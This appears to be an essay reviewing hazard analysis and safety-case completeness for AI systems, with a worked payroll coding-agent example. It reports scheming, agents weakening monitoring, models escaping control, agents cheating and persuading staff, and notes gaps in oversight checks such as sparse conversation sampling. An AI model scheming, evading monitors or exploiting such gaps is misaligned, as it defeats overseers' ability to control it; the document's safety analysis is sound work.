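The image generators could be used in many ways, and the researchers found "use of the demo" too vague a system boundary to determine which hazards anyone could control. They instead drew the boundary around making and sharing a particular output, such as a storyboard. This made the analysis possible by excluding most of the generators' uses.

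The calendar agent analysed by Doshi and colleagues has a narrower purpose, and its two requirements, on private information and prompt notice, protect outsiders as well as the user. Doshi and colleagues also mention that the agent might overwrite or delete an important event, but neither requirement forbids this. An agent that deleted such an event would still pass the exhaustive check if it notified everyone promptly and protected private information. The requirements are only an illustration, but they show how a check can cover every run up to a certain length and still miss a danger that the analysts had already identified.

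*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offers a reusable table of causes for one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI. It excludes malicious people, AI controllers and interactions among several AI agents. The researchers did not compare it with other methods, and they know of no hazard analysis technique that is guaranteed to find everything.

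| Study | Loss set | System model | What it lists | Compared with | Claim about coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius | 6, all the company's; 1 analysed | 13 entities in an AI company | 18 hazards, 4 printed; 15 unsafe control actions printed, 4 followed further | A safety-case sketch | Finds causes that unstructured methods may miss |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* | 6, all the developer's | 3 controllers, 7 control actions | 8 hazards, 22 unsafe control actions | Two other systems-safety methods | Exploratory |
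| *From Silos to Systems* | 14 across three systems | 9 control diagrams | Hazards for each system; three broad types of unsafe control action | Published work and experts | Loss scenario types not exhaustive |
| Doshi and colleagues | Privacy and timely communication | A calendar agent with 3 tools | 2 safety requirements | The same agent without enforced rules | No violation in any run up to a fixed length |
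| *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* | Left to the user | People controlling a process that contains an AI | A table of causes | Nothing | No guarantee |
| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | Written freely by a language model | Control structures written by a language model, for conventional systems and for the tool itself | 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, across five vendors' models | The tool's own 29 principles | Complete by construction, for the slots only |

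### Starting from extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) starts from a much larger loss, human extinction. It argues that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart and some could adapt. It therefore describes a chain of events in which an AI-related danger has real effects, these spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover.

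In fault-tree terms, the links sit under an AND gate, so blocking any one of them blocks the pathway. Blocking the last links is especially useful because many pathways share them. Food stores could help survivors recover whether the catastrophe began with a pathogen or a war, much as a relief valve protects a tank whichever heating control has failed. According to the paper, analysts must also examine alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming anything about the overall risk. The choice of loss matters too, because if extinction were the only loss, a disaster that killed half of humanity would count as a success.

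*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes the nuclear approach as its model and explains why that approach could not simply be copied. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts, and an AI system may find new ways to fail.

Their assessors instead work through a taxonomy of the AI system's capabilities and knowledge, what it can act on, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they look for hazards, trace how these could lead to harm, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

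This approach should search more widely than asking experts to name their worries. But Wisakanto and colleagues describe the search as sampling, and even a systematic sample can miss risks. A risk that nobody sampled adds nothing to the total, just like an initiating event missing from a reactor study. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety, and they recommend leaving an ample margin for unforeseen risks.

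### Developers' lists of pathways

Anthropic has published risk reports that start from a catastrophe and work back to the ways its models might contribute to it. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The report was a trial run, and no decision under the company's scaling policy yet depended on it.

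By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report listed eight pathways for catastrophic misalignment. They include a model escaping the company's control, and a model causing harm from inside another AI developer or a major government. The report divides the expected harm, before any safeguards, into harm through these eight pathways and harm through any other:

$$D = D_{\text{listed}} + D_{\text{other}}.$$

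$D_{\text{other}}$ is Kaplan and Garrick's "everything else" category, and it makes the division exhaustive by definition. Deciding whether the list covers most of the risk then requires judging how large $D_{\text{other}}$ is. Anthropic deserves credit for making this a separate question, which a plain list of eight would have hidden.

Covering most of the risk before safeguards is not the same as covering most of what remains after them. Suppose, for illustration, that the eight pathways account for 90% of the expected harm, and that safeguards reduce this part by 95% but do nothing about the rest. The remaining harm is

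$$0.9\times0.05+0.1=0.145,$$

and the unlisted pathways now account for 69% of it. Broad safeguards, such as monitoring everything a model does, should work against some unlisted pathways too, which would make that share smaller. But the better the safeguards against the listed pathways, the more the conclusion depends on the unlisted ones.

A report can also describe its scope too broadly. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed some passages to clarify that they covered risks from failures like those already seen in that model, "not all future alignment risks". The correction was useful because readers could have thought the passages covered every kind of failure.

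METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. Its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It later reviewed a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. After the last review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

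When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on that evidence again. Even with this access, a reviewer who starts from a developer's list may miss the same hazards the developer missed, and in the pilot METR had to take many of the claims on trust. It said then that outsiders should also do their own assessments, which might start from different threats. Such review is not yet routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

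### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can list hazards far faster than people can. To judge such a list, researchers need to know its *precision*, the share of its entries that are right, and its *recall*, the share of real hazards it includes. Only recall measures completeness, and it is much harder to establish because nobody has the full list of real hazards.

Early studies mostly measured the quality of models' answers. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two experienced analysts sorted a model's answers from an STPA of a simple water heater into useful, incorrect and not useful. A model could do very well on that test by listing only a few obvious hazards.

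Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's safety analyses of an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand with those of human experts. They found ChatGPT unreliable when it worked alone, but thought it might outperform the experts with careful human involvement. Prompts written specifically for STPA made its answers more relevant, but ChatGPT tended to be less comprehensive. Those models are several generations old, so this trade-off may not hold for current ones, but researchers should still measure both relevance and comprehensiveness.

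In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested language models on existing STPA analyses by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. Agreement with existing analyses is useful for filling in and linking entries, but it is limited evidence of completeness. A model that reproduced an expert list perfectly would also reproduce its omissions, and one that found a hazard the experts had missed might score lower for it.

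*SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for the hazard analysis that car makers use. Models often identified the main malfunction but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a curve, a slippery road or poor visibility. They also often misjudged how well a driver could avoid the accident. Car makers use that judgement, the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to decide how strict the safety requirements should be, so one wrong answer can change them. The missing circumstances would matter just as much in STPA, where a control action is unsafe only in a particular context.

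In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely, so the slots for unsafe control actions can't make up for a controller that the model left out. The paper also tests whether models analysing its STPA tool rediscover the 29 principles meant to govern it. A pair of stronger models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. This shows that the choice of model matters a lot, but not that 29 principles are enough, because the researchers had derived eight of them by analysing tools of the same kind, and a program counted a principle as recovered when the text matched certain patterns.

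There is no agreed expert list of hazards for AI systems to compare an analysis with. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, describes it as unclear which hazardous events analysts should identify. It gives the example of a badly specified goal, which might always be a hazard or might be one only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. Under Leveson and Thomas's definitions, such a goal would be a cause of hazards rather than a hazard, but the definitions don't determine which hazards it leads to.

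### More hazards, or all of them?

Most of this evidence shows that a method found something new. To estimate how much is still missing, researchers could borrow a technique that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another independently finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, so it has probably found about two thirds of all the hazards. The estimated total is

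$$N\approx\frac{40\times30}{20}=60.$$

The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so about ten are still missing.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy hazards. This is a serious concern for language models because many have learned from similar text. The estimate also depends on recognising when two entries mean the same thing. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* at first reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. For most kinds of entry, its improved word matching still found agreement 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a comparison by meaning did. If poor matching reduced the overlap above from 20 to 10, the estimated total would double to 120.

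Incidents provide a more direct test. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the incidents had already happened, so the engineers may have known what to look for. The pilot also did not study the behaviour of an AI.

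*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert-ranked list of security risks with a large collection of incidents sorted by a classifier. The classifier's precision ranged from 93% for some risks to 13% for another, which means that only about one in eight incidents assigned to that risk belonged there. Researchers who trusted the labels without checking them could conclude that incidents had confirmed an entry on the list when most of those incidents were about something else.

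None of the STPA studies of AI systems above tested its hazard list against later incidents, but some informal comparisons are possible. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* listed the hazard that a system influences the tools used to monitor it. Four months later, in October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened the company's monitoring, which fits that hazard well. Vaid's experiments, in which agents learned from one another to cheat, fit the paper's list less well, because its control structure has a single agent and no arrow for one agent influencing another.

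The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is harder to classify. The paper's list of hazards includes an agent with more permissions than its task requires, which might cover the breach if read generously. But the only losses that could apply are the developer's own, such as damage to its reputation or legal standing. Neither the paper's set of losses nor Mylius's includes losses to the Australian government, whose files the agent opened.

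## When does a relative completeness claim carry weight in a safety case?

Most analysts who have applied these methods to AI systems call their hazard lists incomplete. A safety case that goes through such a list and concludes that the system is safe therefore has a gap in its argument. A claim of relative completeness can fill the gap if other people can check it and it covers the losses that matter to whoever approves the system.

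### Showing that the parts cover the whole

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a notation for safety cases. A claim is a statement that is true or false, and an argument explains why smaller claims or items of evidence establish a larger one. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived a few standard types of argument step from real cases. The *decomposition block*, the type that matters most for hazard lists, divides one claim into several. For example, it can divide "the system is safe" into a separate claim about each hazard.

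Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way to use these blocks, in which the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one and not merely make it likely. Engineers who divide a claim by hazard therefore need evidence that the list of hazards is complete. This requirement goes into a *side claim*, which needs its own support. With $L$ for the losses and $H$ for the listed hazards, the argument is:

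$$\text{no run enters } H,\ \text{ and every run that ends in } L \text{ first enters } H \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{no run ends in } L.$$

Evidence that the safeguards work shows that no run enters $H$. The rest of the premise is relative completeness.

The safety of the parts must also imply the safety of the whole. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) discusses a system that needs only one of its two redundant units. Showing that the system is safe with unit A alone and with unit B alone leaves out the case where both units work and interfere with each other.

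A *defeater* is a reason why part of an argument might fail. Suppose an electrician has fitted a new light, and the case for "the light is OK" covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a side claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that all three could work today and fail next week. Until someone answers this defeater, the side claim and everything that depends on it count as unsupported, which is different from false. The list of parts was fine, but the electrician should have defined "OK" to include working for a stated period. Similarly, a hazard list can cover the top claim as written and still fail because that claim leaves out a loss.

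Engineers can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a *residual doubt* if the risk is small enough. Small doubts can add up, as screened-out hazards can in a nuclear assessment. When engineers suspect a gap but can't identify it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim, without evidence, that reads "something missing here". This placeholder shows that the argument is unfinished, unlike Kaplan and Garrick's "everything else" category.

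Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished only when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and a case falls short if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Taken literally, this standard would rule out every hazard list, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". In practice, the side claim has to rest on how well people searched for hazards.

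One way to search for missing hazards is to have a separate team write a *countercase*, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, so it has more reason to search than the people who wrote the list. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) also recommend outside challengers, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They examined seven components of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component ($0.993^7\approx0.95$), which is more than most completeness claims deserve.

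Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write product code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death, or a loss of more than $10 million, over the lifetime of the products. The draft divides the permitted risk between human malice, honest mistakes by the agent, and *scheming*, in which the agent covertly pursues goals of its own:

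$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{20{,}000}}_{\text{malice}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{mistakes}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{40{,}000}}_{\text{scheming}}$$

Only the scheming branch is worked out. Three quarters of the permitted risk therefore depends on other safety cases, which were outside the project.

The draft requires every harmful scenario to belong to exactly one branch. An upper limit on the risk still holds if branches overlap, because counting a scenario twice only makes the total too high, but a gap makes the total too low. The draft assigns scenarios with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues record as a defeater that they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. If a scheming agent talked an employee into sabotage, for instance, two teams might each assume that the other was dealing with it.

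### From losses to evidence in eight steps

Mylius outlines an eight-step pattern for turning an STPA into a safety case in CAE. A step may be complete by construction, meaning the procedure leaves nothing out. Its completeness may also depend on enumeration, where a person or program goes through a finite list, or on judgement.

| Step | What the analyst does | What its completeness rests on |
|---|---|---|
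| 1 | Claims that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context | Judgement about what "safe" and the context include |
| 2 | Divides this claim into unacceptable losses | Judgement about which losses to include; then construction, if "safe" means that none of them happens |
| 3 | Claims, for each loss, that the system prevents it | Enumeration of the losses |
| 4 | Argues that preventing certain hazards prevents each loss | Judgement, or a proof if there is a formal system model |
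| 5 | Argues that particular control actions prevent each hazard | Judgement, since somebody has to draw the control structure |
| 6 | Identifies the ways each control action could be unsafe | Construction for the four categories; enumeration of contexts; judgement about which variables define a context |
| 7 | Identifies loss scenarios for each unsafe control action | Construction for the four classes in Thomas's newer process; judgement about the causes within them |
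| 8 | Gives evidence that safeguards are in place or requirements met | Enumeration of the safeguards; judgement about the strength of the evidence |

Analysts rely on judgement at nearly every step. Mylius argues that the pattern can build confidence that a safety case has not missed any causes. It should help, but the loss scenarios in step 7 are the most open-ended list, and if analysts miss a cause there, they won't look for evidence against it in step 8.

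They could reduce this dependence by adding evidence at step 5 for safeguards that work against a hazard whatever its cause, such as an alarm that sounds whenever a confidential computer connects to the internet.

Mylius's stronger argument for the pattern is that the links from losses down to evidence show which parts of the case to revise when the system changes or an incident disproves an assumption.

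### A coding agent at a payroll company

Suppose a company that makes payroll software lets an AI agent write some of its code. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the company's computers, and has an account on the company's code repository. Engineers review its changes, and the approved ones go into the live payroll service. The company wants to prevent three losses:

- L1: Payroll records reach someone outside the company who is not entitled to them.
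- L2: The service pays someone the wrong amount.
- L3: The company permanently loses its source code.

The system model, dated 1 December 2026, gives the agent three ways to affect anything outside the sandbox: a network connection, its repository account, and changes that go live. The company assumes that the agent may do anything these allow, and lists four hazards:

- H1: The sandbox can connect to something other than the repository.
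- H2: The live service contains a change by the agent that can disclose payroll records.
- H3: The live service contains a change by the agent that can cause a wrong payment.
- H4: Every copy of the source code is one that the agent could damage.

Three losses and three ways out make nine combinations to check. The agent could cause any of the losses over a network connection, but only once H1 has occurred. It could use a live change to disclose records (H2), cause a wrong payment (H3) or destroy the source code (H4). It could use its repository account to destroy the code (H4), but the account alone can't pay anyone, and it can't disclose records to outsiders if only employees can read the repository. The list is therefore complete for this model, which a reader can confirm in a few minutes.

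An earlier draft of H4 might have been "the agent's account can delete the backup". A reviewer could then ask what happens if the agent damages the repository and the nightly backup overwrites the good copy with the damaged one. The agent's account has no access to the backup, so the drafted hazard does not occur, but the code is still lost. The final wording covers this case because a backup that the system overwrites every night is a copy that the agent could damage.

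The claim depends on five assumptions, each with its own check.

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The sandbox has no technical exit that is missing from the model | Outside testers look for one before approval and every three months |
| Only employees can read the repository | A program compares its accounts with the staff list every day |
| The agent's code runs only in the sandbox and the live service | Security staff search the logs of other computers every week |
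| The AI model, its tools and its permissions are the same as on 1 December | A program checks them before every task |
| Engineers do nothing at the agent's suggestion except approve, reject or request changes | Reviewers read 50 randomly chosen conversations a month |

A new AI model would not by itself make the hazard list wrong, because the list already allows for the worst behaviour. But if testers found no other exit while working with the old model, that is weaker evidence about a more capable model.

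The check on the engineers is the least reliable. If one conversation in a hundred led an engineer to do something else, a sample of 50 would contain none of those conversations about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$. Reviewers would have to read about 300 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%.

A bad way to write the claim would be:

> We have identified all the hazards of our AI coding agent.

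This is almost certainly false, and when an unlisted hazard turns up, nobody will know which part of the analysis to correct. A better version is:

> Hazards H1 to H4 are a complete list for losses L1 to L3, relative to the system model of 1 December 2026 and under the five assumptions listed with it. In that model, the agent cannot contribute to any of these losses unless one of the hazards occurs first. We do not claim to have listed every cause or to have covered other losses. This claim expires on 1 March 2027. We will withdraw it sooner, and stop the agent, if a check fails or if anyone reports a loss or near miss that occurred without any of H1 to H4 occurring first.

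Suppose the reviewers find in January that an engineer used a computer that holds payroll records to run a command the agent had suggested. No records leaked, but the assumption about engineers has failed. The company withdraws the claim, adds the engineers' actions to the model as a fourth way out, and checks three new combinations. It will probably need to list another hazard, such as "someone with access to payroll records is about to run an unreviewed command from the agent".

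### Objections to the claim

The company's claim could have been false, even though the company chose its own losses and drew its own model. Those choices only determine what would make the claim true. With the earlier draft of H4, the company would have made the same kind of claim and been wrong. Some lists are complete by definition, such as one that counts every state as a hazard, but they give designers nothing specific to prevent.

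Outsiders can easily find errors, such as missing hazards, in a short, specific list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies on whether they justify what they leave out. One company listed four kinds of hazard: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; influence operations; and bias. It scored 10% on this criterion because it gave no reason for omitting loss of control and automated AI research.

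Critics can also rightly object that analysts who no longer have to ask whether they found every hazard still have to ask whether they chose the right losses and drew an accurate model. The change helps only if these new questions are easier. For the payroll company, most of them are, because a program can compare accounts with a staff list, and people with no training in hazard analysis can say whether a loss is missing. But finding out whether the sandbox has another exit is nearly as hard as the original problem.

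Writing the assumptions down also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If the company is 99% sure of each of the five assumptions and they are independent, it can be about 95% sure that all five hold. If it is 90% sure of each, it can be only about 59% sure that all five hold.

Analysts can also check their choice of losses against other people's lists. For the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues compared their draft with British government guidance on employees who might harm their employer. They found that they had paid little attention to leaks of commercial information and had not considered that the agent might influence employees or help an outside attacker get in. They had assigned misuse to another safety case, but they acknowledge that in a real project such an omission might mean that the analysts had chosen the wrong risks to study. The same comparison would show that the payroll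 company's loss set includes the destruction of the source code but not its theft.

A third worry is that readers will remember "complete" and forget the qualification. Google DeepMind published an argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument covered only Google's internal use and, as Barrett and colleagues point out, it relied on Google's oversight, which customers do not get. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, far above what many customers would accept. Customers who remembered only the conclusion would be relying on protection they did not have.

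Careful wording cannot prevent this, because some people will hear about the claim without reading it. An expiry date helps more, since somebody has to check the conditions again when the claim lapses. Barrett and colleagues also propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the case, predict how the system will behave, and challenge the argument. They have designed such tests but not tried them. At the payroll company, it might be enough to ask a manager what would make the company withdraw the claim. A manager who can't answer has probably heard that the list is complete, but not under what conditions.

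### Bounded deployments and open-ended use

The payroll agent does one job in one company. It is less clear whether relative completeness claims make sense for an AI model that millions of people can use for almost anything.

The most cautious position is that relative completeness claims are meaningful only for a bounded deployment. Barrett and colleagues wrote the RobotCorp case on this basis. It covers one combination of AI model, supporting software and permissions at a time. After any update, the agent may only propose changes until engineers have validated the new combination. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent for a similar reason.

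Boundaries can be hard to draw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little practical guidance for systems that combine parts from several vendors, and notes that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse a system. Bounded claims also don't combine automatically. A thousand companies could each have a complete hazard list for their own agent without any of the lists covering what the agents do to one another.

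*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the position that a claim made at the level of losses can hold for any use of the system. It works down from unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the developer's servers. One of its four types of argument is that an AI system is incapable of causing a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

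But they do not think naming the outcomes is enough, so their framework also requires developers to describe the deployment, limit its duration and justify their assumptions about it. They admit that testers are unlikely to think of every dangerous strategy, and ask only that testers be about as good at finding such strategies as the users and AI systems that might pursue them.

A completeness claim can hold for any use of a model if every route to the loss passes through a bottleneck. For example, a model's weights can leave the building only over a connection or on a physical device, so a hazard list based on these exits does not depend on how people use the model. Deaths have no comparable bottleneck, since a model could contribute to them through medical advice, a power grid or a weapon.

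Analysts also have to show that a supposed bottleneck is real. Google DeepMind treated stealth and situational awareness as abilities that a scheming model would need to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that Google DeepMind had not first listed the pathways to harm and shown that each one required both. One defeater they recorded is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, in which case it could do harm without much stealth.

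A completeness claim has content even before anybody has validated the system model. The nine combinations in the payroll example establish that if the model is accurate, none of the losses can happen without a listed hazard. That is true before anyone has tested the sandbox, and testers can use it to decide what to look for, but it doesn't yet support a conclusion about the real agent. The strictest position is that the claim is empty until the model has been validated. Bloomfield and Rushby come near to this, since they would treat a division by hazards as unfinished without evidence that the list is complete. Rae's doubts about models that are easy to analyse also lend it support. But if validation had to be complete, every completeness claim would always be empty, because nobody can completely validate a model of a real system.

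It seems better to treat validation as a matter of degree, and to make most completeness claims about bounded deployments, where people can do more of the checks. Developers of general-purpose models could still make claims about losses with a bottleneck, and could help their customers with the rest. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of railway and car components do. They also report that developers do not currently give customers safety cases to build on. If its supplier published such conditions, the payroll company could add them to its own five assumptions and check them too.
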